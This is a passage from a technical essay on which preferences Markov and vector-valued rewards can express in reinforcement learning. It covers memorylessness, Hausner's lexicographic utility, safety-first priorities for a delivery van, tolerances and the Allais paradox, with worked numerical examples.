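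A zero multiplier solves this problem. If fish at lunch has a reward of 1 and a multiplier of 0, dinner no longer affects the day's value. If pasta at lunch has a reward of 0 and a multiplier of 1, and fish at dinner has a reward of 1, the three acceptable days are each worth 1 and the other is worth 0. No such choice of multipliers works for the woman who wants each dish once.

Changing a policy's action in one state at a time can reveal that a task is impossible. If a policy is not optimal, changing its action in some single state improves it. When a reward makes every acceptable policy better than every unacceptable one, these improvements never lead from an acceptable policy to an unacceptable one. Any two acceptable policies must therefore be connected by a chain of acceptable policies, each differing from the next in one state. Fish then pasta differs from pasta then fish in two states,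 and changing only one of them gives the same dish twice. Abel and colleagues' task, in which a robot must always move in the same direction on a grid, is impossible for the same reason, because changing direction in only one square breaks the rule.

There is also an exact test, which starts by listing how often the agent takes each action in each state under each policy, with later visits discounted. A policy's value is the sum, over all state-action pairs, of the frequency times the reward. Without discounting, the frequencies for the woman's four possible days are as follows.

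| Day | Fish at lunch | Pasta at lunch | Fish at dinner | Pasta at dinner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fish, pasta | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Pasta, fish | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Fish, fish | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Pasta, pasta | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The two acceptable rows average ½ in every column, and so do the two unacceptable rows. The acceptable days therefore have the same total value as the unacceptable days whatever the rewards are, so the two acceptable days cannot both be better than both unacceptable ones. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) gives the general rule that a Markov reward can put all acceptable policies above some threshold and all others below it if and only if no weighted average of the acceptable rows equals a weighted average of the unacceptable ones.

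Using several rewards, each with its own threshold, can avoid this problem for deterministic policies. If one reward counts fish, another counts pasta, and each total must be at least 1, only the two acceptable days pass. But if the thresholds apply to expected totals, a policy of tossing a coin at lunch and eating the same dish twice would also pass, although every day it produced would be unacceptable.

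Because a policy's value is linear in the rewards, Abel and colleagues can search for suitable rewards by linear programming, a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities. Their algorithms either find a reward function or correctly determine that none exists, in time polynomial in the size of the process and the task description. That description can be long, since ten states with three actions each allow 59,049 deterministic policies. The method also requires rewards that can take infinitely many values. If the designer can use only finitely many, a version of the problem becomes NP-hard, so an efficient algorithm is unlikely to exist.

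To see how common the problem is, Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies, 200 for each setting, mostly in processes with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward, and this happened more often when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. The problem is therefore not limited to contrived examples, but these frequencies do not measure how often a real task would fail, because designers do not choose tasks at random.

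### Several objectives, risk and possibilities

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, define a task as a ranking of all policies, because a learning program may never find the best one. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also favors rankings, which contain strictly more information than a division into acceptable and unacceptable policies. If the task is only to make one deterministic policy optimal, a reward of 1 for each action that policy prescribes and 0 for every other action is enough.

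Skalse and Abate begin with agents that have several reward functions and rank policies by the expected discounted total of each. They prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce such a ranking only if that reward is a weighted sum of the original rewards. A single Markov reward therefore cannot represent most ways of trading off the objectives, including maximizing the smallest total and maximizing one total while keeping another above a limit.

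An agent that maximizes the smallest of several expected totals can violate independence, one of the VNM axioms. Skalse and Abate suggest that maximizing the smallest total can require memory, because the best choice may depend on which objective has received more so far, but their definition uses expected totals, so memory is not the real obstacle. Suppose a robot nurse divides ten hours between two patients, and its score is the smaller of their expected hours of care. Spending every hour with the same patient scores 0. Tossing a coin each hour gives each patient five expected hours, so it scores 5 without any memory. A single coin toss at the start, which decides who gets all ten hours, also scores 5. Independence implies that a coin toss between two equally good plans is exactly as good as either of them, so this single toss should score 0.

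Skalse and Abate study attitudes to risk by comparing two reward functions with the same discount factor. If the factor is at least 0.5 and both functions order all infinite sequences of states and actions the same way, the total discounted reward under one is a positive affine transformation of the total under the other. Changing the reward function therefore cannot turn an agent that maximizes the expected total into one that maximizes the expected square root of that total. The theorem uses only comparisons between outcomes that are certain, while the earlier argument that discounting money implies risk neutrality also relied on gambles.

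They leave open whether the discount factor must be at least 0.5, but an example shows that some lower limit is necessary. Suppose the factor is 0.1 and the agent always has three actions, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2. At the first step where two sequences differ, their rewards differ by at least 1, and all later rewards together can change the comparison by at most 0.1 × 2/0.9 ≈ 0.22. The first difference therefore decides which sequence is better. Raising the middle reward to 1.5 keeps the same order, since the smallest difference is then 0.5, which is still more than 0.22, but the new totals are not an affine transformation of the old ones.

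Skalse and Abate also discuss modal tasks, which depend on what the agent could do, such as the instruction to remain able to return to the start. In any one process, an ordinary reward can express this instruction by penalizing every state from which the agent cannot return. But suppose a robot may work in either of two buildings that differ only in whether the cellar door opens from the inside. The reward should penalize entering the cellar only in the building where the door does not. Skalse and Abate prove that no single reward function expresses a modal task in every process, unless the task does not really depend on the transition probabilities. Letting the reward depend on more of the past would not help, because a robot that has never tried the door can have the same history in both buildings.

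### Objectives with different discount factors

Two memoryless objectives can combine into one that is not memoryless. Suppose a household robot serves Ann, whose discount factor is 0.5, and Ben, whose discount factor is 0.9, and maximizes the sum of their utilities. It can give either three units of reward to Ann or one unit to Ben. If it acts now, it prefers to give Ann three units. If the same three uneventful steps come before either option, the preference reverses, because Ann's three units are then worth 3 × 0.5³ = 0.375, while Ben's one unit is worth 0.9³ = 0.729.

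The proof of the memorylessness theorem shows why no multiplier can fix this. Let A and B be the utilities of some future for Ann and Ben. The robot values that future at A + B now and at 0.5A + 0.9B after one uneventful step. If the robot were memoryless, 0.5A + 0.9B would have to equal m(A + B) plus a constant, for some multiplier m. When A and B can vary separately, m would have to be both 0.5 and 0.9.

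Bowling and colleagues credit Pitis, Bailey and Ba with proving in 2022 that some problems with several objectives cannot be reduced to a single scalar objective. The title of the follow-up paper, *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023), states the conclusion for objectives like Ann's and Ben's.

The robot can stay consistent by tracking w, the weight of Ben's rewards relative to Ann's. This weight starts at 1. If the current step gives x to Ann and y to Ben, the robot can use a reward of x + wy and a multiplier of 0.5, and then replace w with 0.9w/0.5 = 1.8w. After three steps, w is about 5.83, so one unit for Ben is worth more than three for Ann. Since w depends only on the number of steps taken, the robot needs only a clock to track it.

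If the robot instead reset w to 1 at every step, it would not need a clock, but it would not follow its own plans. It would plan to help Ben in three steps, but when the time came, it would help Ann. Using a clock prevents this reversal, but it gives Ben more weight relative to Ann at every step. After ten steps, one unit for Ben counts as much as about 357 units for Ann, which may not be what people mean by giving the two equal weight.

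### Evidence from cold water and restaurants

People sometimes prefer an experience with more pain to one with less. Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, asked 32 men to put a hand in painfully cold water in two trials. In the short trial, the men kept one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In the long trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for another 30 seconds while the water warmed to 15 °C, which was still painful but less so for most of them. When the men chose which trial to repeat, 69 percent chose the long one.

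Most participants chose a minute of stronger pain followed by half a minute of milder pain over the minute alone, which conflicts with memorylessness. Half a minute of milder pain is presumably worse than nothing on its own, although the experiment did not offer that choice. With a positive multiplier, adding it after the minute of stronger pain must then also be worse than stopping there.

*Memories of colonoscopy* (Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman, 2003) reports a similar effect in a hospital. The study randomly assigned 682 patients to a normal examination or one that ended with a short extra period of milder discomfort. Patients who had the longer examination rated the whole procedure as slightly less unpleasant. This supports the finding about how people remember pain, but ratings are weaker evidence about preferences than choices.

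Kahneman and colleagues explained their result by proposing that people remember how bad a painful episode was mostly from its worst and final moments, and that its length matters little. If that is right, the participants may have wanted less total pain but misremembered which trial had more. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people's choices violate memorylessness than that their considered preferences do.

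A preference for sequences that improve over time is easier to reconcile with the axiom. In *Preferences for Sequences of Outcomes*, Loewenstein and Prelec (1993) asked about the timing of dinners, using students who liked a fancy French restaurant better than a local Greek one. Eighty percent preferred a French dinner in one month to the same dinner in two months. But when the students had to order a French dinner and a Greek dinner, with one in one month and the other in two months, 57 percent put the Greek dinner first. At least 37 percent of the students therefore gave both answers.

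Multipliers can explain this combination, but a constant discount factor below 1 cannot, because it always favors having the better dinner first. Suppose the French dinner has a reward of 4 and the Greek dinner a reward of 2. A French dinner multiplies the value of what follows by 0.4, perhaps because other restaurants seem dull afterward, while a Greek dinner leaves it unchanged. A month at home has a reward of 0 and a multiplier of 0.9.

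| Plan | Calculation | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| French, then home | 4 + 0.4 × 0 | 4 |
| Home, then French | 0 + 0.9 × 4 | 3.6 |
| French, then Greek | 4 + 0.4 × 2 | 4.8 |
| Greek, then French | 2 + 1 × 4 | 6 |

Pitis cites a review by Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), which concluded that the usual discounted model "has little empirical support" as a description of people. Pitis replies that people often violate rationality, so this evidence does not show that discounting is wrong as a norm. But the students need not have been irrational, because their answers satisfy memorylessness with suitable multipliers. The cold-water choices are harder to defend this way.

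### Adding memory to the state

The usual remedy for a violation of memorylessness is to include the relevant part of the past in the state. The woman in the canteen needs one bit of memory to record whether she had fish or pasta at lunch. "Dinner after fish" and "dinner after pasta" then become different states. If she gets a reward of 1 for eating pasta after fish or fish after pasta, and no other rewards, her two acceptable days have a value of 1 and the other days have a value of 0. She can forget the bit before lunch the next day. Bowling and colleagues note that Abel and colleagues resolved the entailment example in 2022 with a simple procedure for constructing states.

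The agent, like the designer, may need the memory. If the woman can choose both meals, she can plan to have fish at lunch and pasta at dinner. But if the canteen chooses her lunch at random, she has to remember what she ate, just as the agent had to remember its route when roadworks determined it.

For the cold-water experiment, the state could record the worst pain so far and the latest pain. Suppose the utility of an episode is minus the average of these two numbers. An episode with a constant pain of 8 has utility −8, and adding a milder period with a pain of 5 raises this to −(8 + 5)/2 = −6.5. The milder period has a reward of 1.5 when it follows the stronger pain, but −5 when it comes alone. The two recorded numbers are enough to compute the next reward, however long the episode is.

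Adding memory to the state does not make preferences satisfy the VNM axioms if they violated them before. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between 0 and 1. Suppose its score is the expected total minus four times the variance of the total. Always choosing 1 scores 1.5 − 4 × 0.25 = 0.5, while choosing the opposite of what it received guarantees a total of 1 and so scores 1. The best policy therefore needs one bit of memory. If the state includes that bit, a Markov reward can make the policy optimal, but preferences based on this score still violate the axioms.

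But no reward can reproduce the agent's ranking of lotteries. The agent prefers a certain total of 1 to a certain total of 0. Suppose we now give each option a 50% chance of being replaced by 0. The first becomes a coin toss between 1 and 0, which scores 0.5 − 4 × 0.25 = −0.5, while the second is still a certain 0 and scores 0. The agent's preference reverses, which violates independence. Changing the description of the state cannot remove this violation as long as the agent ranks totals by this score.

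### How much memory is necessary

One can use an agent's preferences to derive what it needs to remember, rather than guessing. Pitis treats two histories as equivalent if they end in the same state and the agent ranks all future policies the same way after both. Each group of equivalent histories becomes a new state. By construction, the agent's ranking of policies depends only on its new state. This is the Markov preference assumption that his other axioms build on.

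In the canteen, histories that end at dinner form two groups, one after fish and one after pasta. The agent's preferences in the two are opposite, so the groups can't be merged, and one bit of memory is the minimum. The square-root agent generally needs a separate state for each amount it may have earned. Pitis warns that the new set of states may be uncountable even if the original set is finite. This requires an uncountable set of actions, because finitely many states and actions allow only countably many finite histories.

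Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, develops this idea for problems with a fixed number of periods, in which a person chooses how much to consume while an outside state changes at random. Two histories are equivalent under his definition if they meet three conditions:

- They end in the same outside state.
- The person is indifferent between them when the same plan follows both.
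- They remain equivalent after any common next step, consisting of the same consumption and the same next outside state.

The last condition ensures that the new state can be updated. Suppose a cautious traveler judges every plan by its worst possible outcome. A storm tomorrow would leave her with no dinner and a utility of 0, whatever she had planned. In good weather she could choose fish or pasta, both worth more than 0, and she would prefer whichever she did not have today. Because the storm is possible, every plan for tomorrow's dinner has a worst outcome of 0.

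The traveler is therefore indifferent today between all these plans, whether she has just had fish or pasta. If we merged the two histories for this reason, she would not know what to order tomorrow in good weather. Haskell's condition keeps the histories separate because they stop being equivalent after a step that leads to good weather.

This problem does not arise for an agent that satisfies Pitis's later axioms. Suppose two plans differ only if the weather is good. Independence lets us ignore bad weather, where the plans are the same, so if good weather has a positive probability, the agent must rank the plans today as it would when good weather arrives. Two histories that lead to the same ranking of plans today must therefore lead to the same ranking after any common next step that can occur. Haskell's consistency axiom is weaker. If one plan is at least as good as another in every outside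 state tomorrow, it must be at least as good today, but the axiom allows differences tomorrow that do not matter today.

Haskell's second condition can also require more memory than Pitis's grouping. Suppose an agent compares whole lives by adding up past and future rewards. Two histories with totals of 3 and 1 lead to the same ranking of future plans, so Pitis would merge them. Under Haskell's definition they are different, because the same plan gives a better life after the first history than after the second. The agent would have to store its total even though the total never affects a choice.

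Haskell proves that his state is the smallest that allows the person's utility to be computed recursively. Once we remove values that can never occur, any other memory that does this must distinguish at least the same histories. If the available choices also depend only on this state, and some technical conditions hold, then some policy based on the state is as good as any policy that uses the entire history. Meeting the condition on choices can require more memory. For example, if the price of lunch limits what someone can afford for dinner, the state must include her remaining money, even if it doesn't affect her tastes.

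### Whether larger states make the axioms empty

The memorylessness axiom may seem to exclude nothing if any violation disappears once the state includes enough of the past. In the extreme case, the state contains the entire history h since a fixed starting point. The history-dependent reward described earlier, u(h·t) − u(h), is then Markov, so every preference that satisfies the VNM axioms becomes additive.

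It even becomes path-oblivious. If each new state has potential φ(h) = u(h), the reward for a step is the potential of its last state minus that of its first. An agent that cares about every detail of its route therefore satisfies the axiom that routes do not matter. This is consistent because two different routes from the starting point can no longer end in the same state.

The construction also adds preferences that the agent did not originally have. The original utilities rank complete histories from the starting point, but the axioms require a ranking of trajectories that start anywhere. The construction fills in the missing comparisons as additivity requires, by defining the utility of a trajectory from one history to a longer one as the longer history's utility minus the shorter one's. If the agent already had preferences about what happens from dinner onward, they might differ from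 the ones added.

Whether preferences are memoryless therefore depends on how the state is described. Under a fixed description, the axiom excludes many preferences. This is why Abel and colleagues, who take the states as given, find tasks that no Markov reward can express.

The amount of memory an agent needs also measures how far its preferences are from satisfying the axiom in the original states. The table shows how many values the memory must be able to take over a 20-step process, including its starting value. It assumes two possible actions at each step for earnings and unrelated utilities, and ten levels of pain.

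| Preference | What to remember | Number of values |
|---|---|---|
| Memoryless | Nothing | 1 |
| One fish and one pasta dish a day | The dish at lunch, if any | 3 |
| Ann and Ben's combined utility | The number of steps taken | 21 |
| Square root of earnings, with 0 or 1 dollar per step | Total earnings | 21 |
| Worst and latest pain | Two levels from 1 to 10, the latest no higher than the worst | 56 |
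| An unrelated utility for every history | The entire history | 2,097,151 |

The measure has to count possible values instead of variables, because a single number with unlimited precision can store a whole history in its digits. An agent that remembers only one number can therefore still have complex preferences.

The difference between 21 values and two million matters for a program that learns by trial and error. If the state contains the entire history, no state occurs twice in one run, and 1,000 runs of 20 steps will cover fewer than 0.1 percent of the 1,048,576 possible complete histories. Skalse and Abate raise a similar concern about tree-shaped processes, in which each state reveals the path that led to it. In such a process, suitable rewards can reproduce any transformation of the original total reward, but finding them requires detailed knowledge of the process, and they no longer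 produce the same behavior in a different process.

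## Without continuity, rewards become vectors ranked by priority

Adding detail to the state can make preferences memoryless but can't make them satisfy continuity. Suppose the operator of a delivery robot thinks no benefit justifies any extra risk of hitting a pedestrian. No real-valued utility can express this preference. If a punctual delivery is worth 1, a late one 0 and hitting a pedestrian −1,000,000, the robot will accept an extra risk of almost one in a million to be on time. A larger penalty lowers this limit but can't reduce it to zero.

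Assigning a utility of minus infinity to hitting someone also fails, because every plan with any chance of hitting someone would then have an expected utility of minus infinity. The robot would be indifferent between a 1 percent risk and a 99 percent risk, but independence requires it to prefer the smaller one.

Preferences can also violate continuity when nothing terrible is at stake. Nakamura (2000), in *Lexicographic Quasilinear Utility*, describes someone who prefers the gamble with the higher expected return and uses variance only to break ties. She prefers a certain 10 dollars to an even chance of 20 dollars or nothing, and she prefers that gamble to a certain 9 dollars. Continuity requires some mixture of 10 and 9 dollars to be as good as the gamble. But any chance of 9 dollars brings the mixture's expected return below 10, which makes it worse than the gamble. With no chance of 9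 dollars, she gets 10 dollars for certain, which is better than the gamble.

She satisfies independence, unlike the agent that subtracted four times the variance from its expected total. If two gambles have the same expected return, the one with the smaller variance also has the smaller expected square, so she ranks gambles by the expected value of x and breaks ties by the expected value of −x².

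### Hausner's theorem

In 1954, the mathematician Melvin Hausner proved that all preferences satisfying completeness, transitivity and independence can be represented by a utility function that assigns each lottery a vector, a list of numbers in order of priority. To compare two vectors, we look at the first entry where they differ, and the vector with the larger number there is better. This is a lexicographic order, like the order of words in a dictionary. The utility function is still linear, so each entry for a lottery is the expected value of that entry across its outcomes.

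Peter Fishburn's *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* (1971) gives a more direct derivation that shows where the priorities come from. It sorts preference intervals, such as the gap between a good and a bad outcome, into classes. Roughly, two intervals belong to the same class if neither is negligible compared with the other, and each class corresponds to one level of priority.

The theorem reduces to von Neumann and Morgenstern's when u has a single entry. More generally, let d be the smallest number of entries needed to represent the preferences. We can then replace a u with d entries by Au + b without changing the preferences it represents, where b is any vector and A is a lower-triangular matrix with positive numbers on its diagonal.

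For vectors with two entries, such a matrix turns (x, y) into (ax, cx + by), where a and b are positive and c is any number. With a = 1, b = 2 and c = 3, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 100) become (1, 3) and (0, 200), so the first is still better. The vectors (1, 0) and (1, 5) become (1, 3) and (1, 13), so the second is still better. Adding a multiple of the first entry to the second doesn't change the ranking, because the second entry only matters when the first entries are equal, and then both vectors gain the same amount.

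Adding even a small multiple of the second entry to the first can reverse the order of two vectors. For example, if (x, y) becomes (x + 0.1y, y), then (1, 0) stays the same but (0, 100) becomes (10, 100), which ranks above (1, 0) instead of below it. The matrix must therefore have zeros above the diagonal.

### Vector rewards and matrix multipliers

Shakerinava and colleagues apply Hausner's theorem to sequences of events that can follow one another in any order. They add the two-case version of memorylessness, which allows some steps to end all influence of the future. Their theorem gives each step a reward vector r(t) and a matrix Γ(t) such that

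u(ε) = 0 and u(t·τ) = r(t) + Γ(t)u(τ).

The proof is the same as for scalar rewards, except that the uniqueness result relates u(L) and u(t·L) by a lower-triangular matrix with a positive diagonal. This matrix is the multiplier Γ(t). If preferences don't depend on what follows t, Γ(t) is zero.

A step can therefore change how much a lower priority counts and add part of a higher priority to a lower one, but a lower priority can never affect a higher one. Earlier work on lexicographic objectives usually assumed diagonal matrices, which keep the priorities separate. Shakerinava and colleagues show that temporal γ-indifference with a fixed γ reduces the matrix to the single number γ, so the agent discounts every priority at the same rate.

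### How many priorities there are

The theorem states that the vectors have finitely many entries, which is not always true. According to Nakamura, Hausner's axioms give infinitely many entries in general and finitely many if the space of lotteries has finite dimension. The dimension is finite if there are finitely many outcomes. In the running example, there are 16 non-empty trajectories and one empty one, so 16 entries are always enough. But if trajectories can have any length, there are infinitely many outcomes.

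Memoryless preferences can still require infinitely many priorities. Suppose a climber on an endless ladder compares two lotteries at the greatest height where their probabilities differ, and prefers the one with the higher probability there. She then prefers any chance of reaching the third rung to being sure of the second, any chance of the fourth to being sure of the third, and so on. Adding one step before both lotteries raises every height by one without changing how she ranks them, so her preferences are memoryless. They also satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence. But each rung needs its own priority, so no finite vector can represent them.

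The theorem therefore needs another condition, such as Nakamura's, which limits the number of entries to n by ruling out longer chains of this kind. Temporal γ-indifference with a fixed γ is also enough if there are finitely many types of step. Every utility is then a weighted sum of the rewards for those types, so the number of entries need not exceed the number of types.

An alternative is to enlarge the number system instead of using vectors. Pedersen and Alexander (2025), in *Formal Power Series Representations in Probability and Expected Utility Theory*, prove that any complete and suitably coherent preferences have utilities in an ordered field that contains the real numbers. Such a field can include a number H that is larger than every real number, with H² infinitely larger than H. If reaching rung n has utility Hⁿ − 1, the climber satisfies the scalar recursion

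u(t·τ) = (H − 1) + H·u(τ).

Her reward is H − 1 and her multiplier is H. But a single number cannot generally replace the matrix, because multiplying by a number scales every priority by the same leading factor.

### One unsafe outcome

Hausner's theorem does not determine how many priorities an agent has or what they are about. Shakerinava and colleagues derive a more specific formula for an agent that considers one outcome, o†, infinitely bad. Their axiom, Safety First, requires that for all lotteries p and q over the other outcomes, and every δ > 0,

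δo† + (1−δ)p ≺ q.

Any risk of the unsafe outcome is worse than no risk, whatever the agent stands to gain. Continuity still holds among safe lotteries, so they have an ordinary utility function u′. *Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory* contains an earlier theorem with a similar structure, in which continuity holds in one part of the space of lotteries and an axiom of incommensurable preference applies to the rest.

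Let [α, p] be the lottery that is safe with probability α, in which case it gives p, and otherwise yields o†. To compare [α, p] with [β, q], suppose that α > β. We can write both as mixtures in which o† has probability 1 − α and the rest has probability α:

- [α, p] = αp + (1−α)o†
- [β, q] = α[β/α, q] + (1−α)o†

If α > β, independence lets us cancel the common part and compare p with [β/α, q]. Only p is completely safe, so it is better by Safety First. If α = β, independence reduces the comparison to p against q. The agent therefore always prefers the higher probability of safety and considers u′ only when those probabilities are equal.

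The following utilities produce this ranking. The unsafe outcome gets (−1, 0), and each safe outcome o gets (0, u′(o)). Taking expected values gives

u([α, p]) = (α − 1, α·u′(p)).

The table applies this formula to three routes for a delivery van, where a crash is the unsafe outcome.

| Route | Probability of no crash | Utility if there is no crash | Utility vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| River road | 0.99 | 10 | (−0.01, 9.9) |
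| Main road | 0.99 | 12 | (−0.01, 11.88) |
| Motorway | 0.98 | 1,000 | (−0.02, 980) |

The motorway is the worst of the three despite its much higher second entry. The main road and the river road are equally safe, so the van takes the main road, which has the higher second entry of the two.

Shakerinava and colleagues describe the second entry as the expected utility given safety, but their formula multiplies this by the probability of safety. The difference affects calculations with mixtures but not the ranking, since the second entry only matters when both lotteries are equally safe. If a coin toss decides between the river road and the motorway, the second entry is (9.9 + 980)/2 = 494.95 and the probability of safety is 0.985. The expected utility given safety is therefore 494.95/0.985 ≈ 502.5, not 505, the average of 10 and 1,000.

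For sequences, memorylessness determines most of the matrix. Let t be a safe step that does not end the influence of the future. If an unsafe outcome follows, with utility (−1, 0), the whole sequence must have one of the utilities allowed for a single outcome, which are (−1, 0) and (0, y) for any y. This is possible only if the first entry of the reward is 0 and the top-left entry of the matrix is 1. The sequence then has the unsafe utility (−1, 0), so the bottom-left entry of the matrix must equal the second entry of the reward. Writing r(t) for that entry and γ(t) for the remaining multiplier, we get

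u(t·τ) = (u₁(τ), [1 + u₁(τ)]r(t) + γ(t)u₂(τ)).

The factor 1 + u₁(τ) is the probability that the rest of the sequence is safe, so the agent keeps the reward for a step only if nothing unsafe happens later. Suppose loading the van has a reward of 5 and a multiplier of 0.9, and the river road comes next. The utility of the two steps is (−0.01, 0.99 × 5 + 0.9 × 9.9) = (−0.01, 13.86). If there is no crash, the two steps have a utility of 5 + 0.9 × 10 = 14, and multiplying this by 0.99, the probability of no crash, gives 13.86.

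### Finding the best policy one priority at a time

Shakerinava and colleagues extend the earlier result for scalar multipliers below 1 to vector rewards. If every diagonal entry of every multiplier is below 1, a finite process has a policy that is best from every starting state and uses no memory or randomization. Maximizing one objective subject to a limit on another does not guarantee such a policy.

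The proof deals with one priority at a time. The first entry follows an ordinary scalar recursion, so dynamic programming finds its best value in each state and the actions that achieve it. We then delete all other actions. Every remaining policy is equally good on the first priority, so the expected first entry from each state is a fixed number. We can treat this number as part of the reward for the second priority, so the second entry also follows a scalar recursion. Repeating this for each entry leaves the policies that are best overall.

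The safety case does not satisfy the theorem's assumption, because the top-left entry of its matrix is exactly 1. Discounting that entry would satisfy the assumption but change the van's preferences. With a factor of 0.99 per step, a crash after 100 steps would count 0.37 times as much as a crash now, so the van would prefer a 2 percent risk of crashing after 100 steps to a 1 percent risk of crashing now.

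The method can fail when a diagonal entry is 1. For example, an agent's first priority might be to reach a goal eventually, and its second to enjoy itself on the way. It can stop at the goal, which gives (1, 0), or wait nearby, which gives (0, 1) and leaves it in the same state. The multipliers for waiting are 1 for the first entry and 0.9 for the second. The first stage keeps both actions, because an agent that waits can still reach the goal afterward. The second stage then selects waiting every time, so the agent never reaches the goal. No policy is best, because waiting once more before stopping always adds some enjoyment.

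This problem does not arise when the goal is to avoid an unsafe outcome, because an agent that waits forever has stayed safe. Let h(s) be the lowest achievable probability of ever crashing, starting from state s. If the agent takes only actions that achieve this minimum when followed by the safest possible behavior, its probability of crashing within n steps is at most h(s) for every n, so its probability of ever crashing is also at most h(s). This argument replaces the first stage of the proof. The second stage is an ordinary discounted problem if every γ(t) is below 1, so the theorem's conclusion also holds for the safety case in finite processes.

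This argument compares policies by their probability of ever having a crash. Bowling and colleagues' rule, which compares policies after the same finite number of steps, can give a different answer. Suppose policy A has a 1 percent risk of a crash on the first step and none afterward. Under policy B, the probability of a crash is 0.1 percent on the first step, 0.09 percent on the second, and so on, falling by a tenth each step, for a total of 1 percent in the limit. The two policies are equally likely to ever have a crash, so the second priority decides between them. But B is safer after every finite number of steps, so the finite-step rule prefers B regardless of the second priority.

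### When tiny risks decide everything

If safety has absolute priority, the size of the difference in risk doesn't matter. The van would avoid the motorway even if taking it raised the risk of a crash by only one in a trillion. Most people don't give even their own survival this kind of priority, since they accept a small risk of dying when they drive across town to see a film.

The second objective matters only when the safest options are exactly tied, which may almost never happen in practice, since the risks of two real routes will differ at some decimal place. A program that learns must also rely on estimates. If it estimates a risk of about 1 in 10,000 from a million simulated trips, the typical random error is about 1 in 100,000. Even if two routes are equally safe, their estimates will usually differ, so chance will determine which one the program chooses.

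The objection is weaker if many options have no risk at all. In an illustration by Shakerinava and colleagues, an agent travels to a target near an unsafe region, and the risk is the share of its path inside that region. Many paths avoid the region, so they tie at zero risk and the agent can choose the shortest. If the agent instead minimizes length plus a finite penalty for risk, it takes a shorter path that cuts through the region.

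Shakerinava and colleagues concede that lexicographic objectives are appropriate only when objectives cannot be traded off, and that such cases may be less common in practice. They offer no new algorithms and say lexicographic optimization is still challenging. They also note that scalar rewards may be enough for a specific task in a known, fixed environment.

Some recent methods nevertheless apply strict priority. In *Safety-Polarized and Prioritized Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues first minimize the probability of being unsafe, then maximize return among the safest policies. They prove that a method for learning which actions to exclude converges, but convergence does not make exact ties in safety more common.

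*Multi-Objective Linear Reinforcement Learning with Lexicographic Rewards* proves an upper limit on the regret for each objective, which is how far the learner's total reward falls short of the best possible. The limit grows with the square root of the number of episodes, so the average shortfall per episode shrinks toward zero. Lower-priority objectives have larger limits. If a parameter for the conflict between objectives equals 10, the limits for the first three objectives are in the ratio 1 : 11 : 111. Even the first objective may fall short during learning, so the learner follows the priority order only approximately during that time.

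### Penalties and tolerances

One alternative is to give the unsafe outcome a large but finite penalty, K. The river road then has an expected utility of 9.9 − 0.01K and the motorway 980 − 0.02K, so the van prefers the river road if K is greater than 97,010. In any one finite process with discounted rewards, a large enough penalty leads to a policy that is also best under absolute priority, because the safest actions are less risky than the others by at least some fixed positive amount.

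The necessary penalty depends on that difference. If the motorway's probability of safety were 0.9899 instead of 0.98, K would have to exceed 9.8 million. So no fixed penalty works for every process, although a designer willing to accept a small enough risk might consider this an advantage. *LPPG-RL* (2025) objects that people have to set extreme weights by hand, with no guarantee that the higher priority will hold. Its method restricts each policy change to directions compatible with the higher-priority objectives.

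A tolerance treats small differences in the first objective as ties, so many estimation errors no longer decide the choice. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) uses a tolerance to plan routes when the first priority is to keep the worst single cost low. At each priority, its algorithm keeps every action whose expected cost is within a small margin of the best, then uses the next priority to choose among them.

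The margins can add up, however. If the van can give up 0.001 in safety at each of 50 steps, its total crash risk could be up to 0.05 higher than necessary.

Tolerances can also make preferences violate transitivity. Suppose routes A, B and C have crash risks of 1.0, 1.4 and 1.8 percent and utilities of 10, 20 and 30 if there is no crash. With a tolerance of 0.5 percentage points, B is better than A and C is better than B, because the 0.4-point differences in risk are small enough to ignore. But A is better than C, because their risks differ by 0.8 points, which exceeds the tolerance.

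Measuring the tolerance from the safest available option avoids the cycle, but then adding a route that the van does not take can change its choice between the other two. The van takes C when only B and C are open, but if A also opens, C is no longer within 0.5 points of the safest route, so the van switches to B.

*LexiSafe* (2026), a method for learning from recorded data, follows the order "safety first, then performance" but also sets a fixed limit on total safety violations. This limit stays the same when a safer option becomes available, so if safety means only staying within it, the agent has no reason to reduce risk further. It will choose a policy that reaches the limit over one with no violations if the first performs even slightly better.

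## Weaker forms of independence

Agents with strict priorities give up continuity but keep independence, so each entry of their utility vectors is still an expected value. Expected values are linear in probability, so raising the chance of a prize from 0 to 1 percent, at the expense of some other prize, adds as much utility as raising it from 98 to 99 percent. This follows from independence, which requires a change to one part of a lottery to have the same effect whatever the rest contains.

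Many people do not choose this way. The economist Maurice Allais described a conflict of this kind in 1953, and later experiments found it to be common. Suppose someone has these two preferences:

- She prefers 3,000 dollars for certain to an 80 percent chance of 4,000.
- She prefers a 20 percent chance of 4,000 dollars to a 25 percent chance of 3,000.

Each option in the second pair gives a 25 percent chance of the corresponding option in the first pair and a 75 percent chance of nothing, so independence requires the same preference in both pairs. If receiving nothing has utility 0, the first preference implies u(3,000) > 0.8u(4,000). The second implies 0.25u(3,000) < 0.2u(4,000), and multiplying by 4 gives u(3,000) < 0.8u(4,000), which contradicts the first.

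### Whether acting over time requires independence

In 1988, the economist Peter Hammond argued that anyone who behaves consistently in decision trees must satisfy independence. A decision tree sets out choices and chance events in the order they occur.

Suppose the woman plays a game that ends with nothing 75 percent of the time. Otherwise, she chooses between 3,000 dollars for certain and an 80 percent chance of 4,000. Before the game starts, planning to take the certain money gives her a 25 percent chance of 3,000, while planning to gamble gives her a 20 percent chance of 4,000. She prefers the second, so she plans to gamble. But if she reaches the choice and considers only the outcomes still possible, she prefers the certain 3,000 and abandons her plan.

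Hammond's argument has three main premises:

- The agent's behavior is defined for every finite decision tree.
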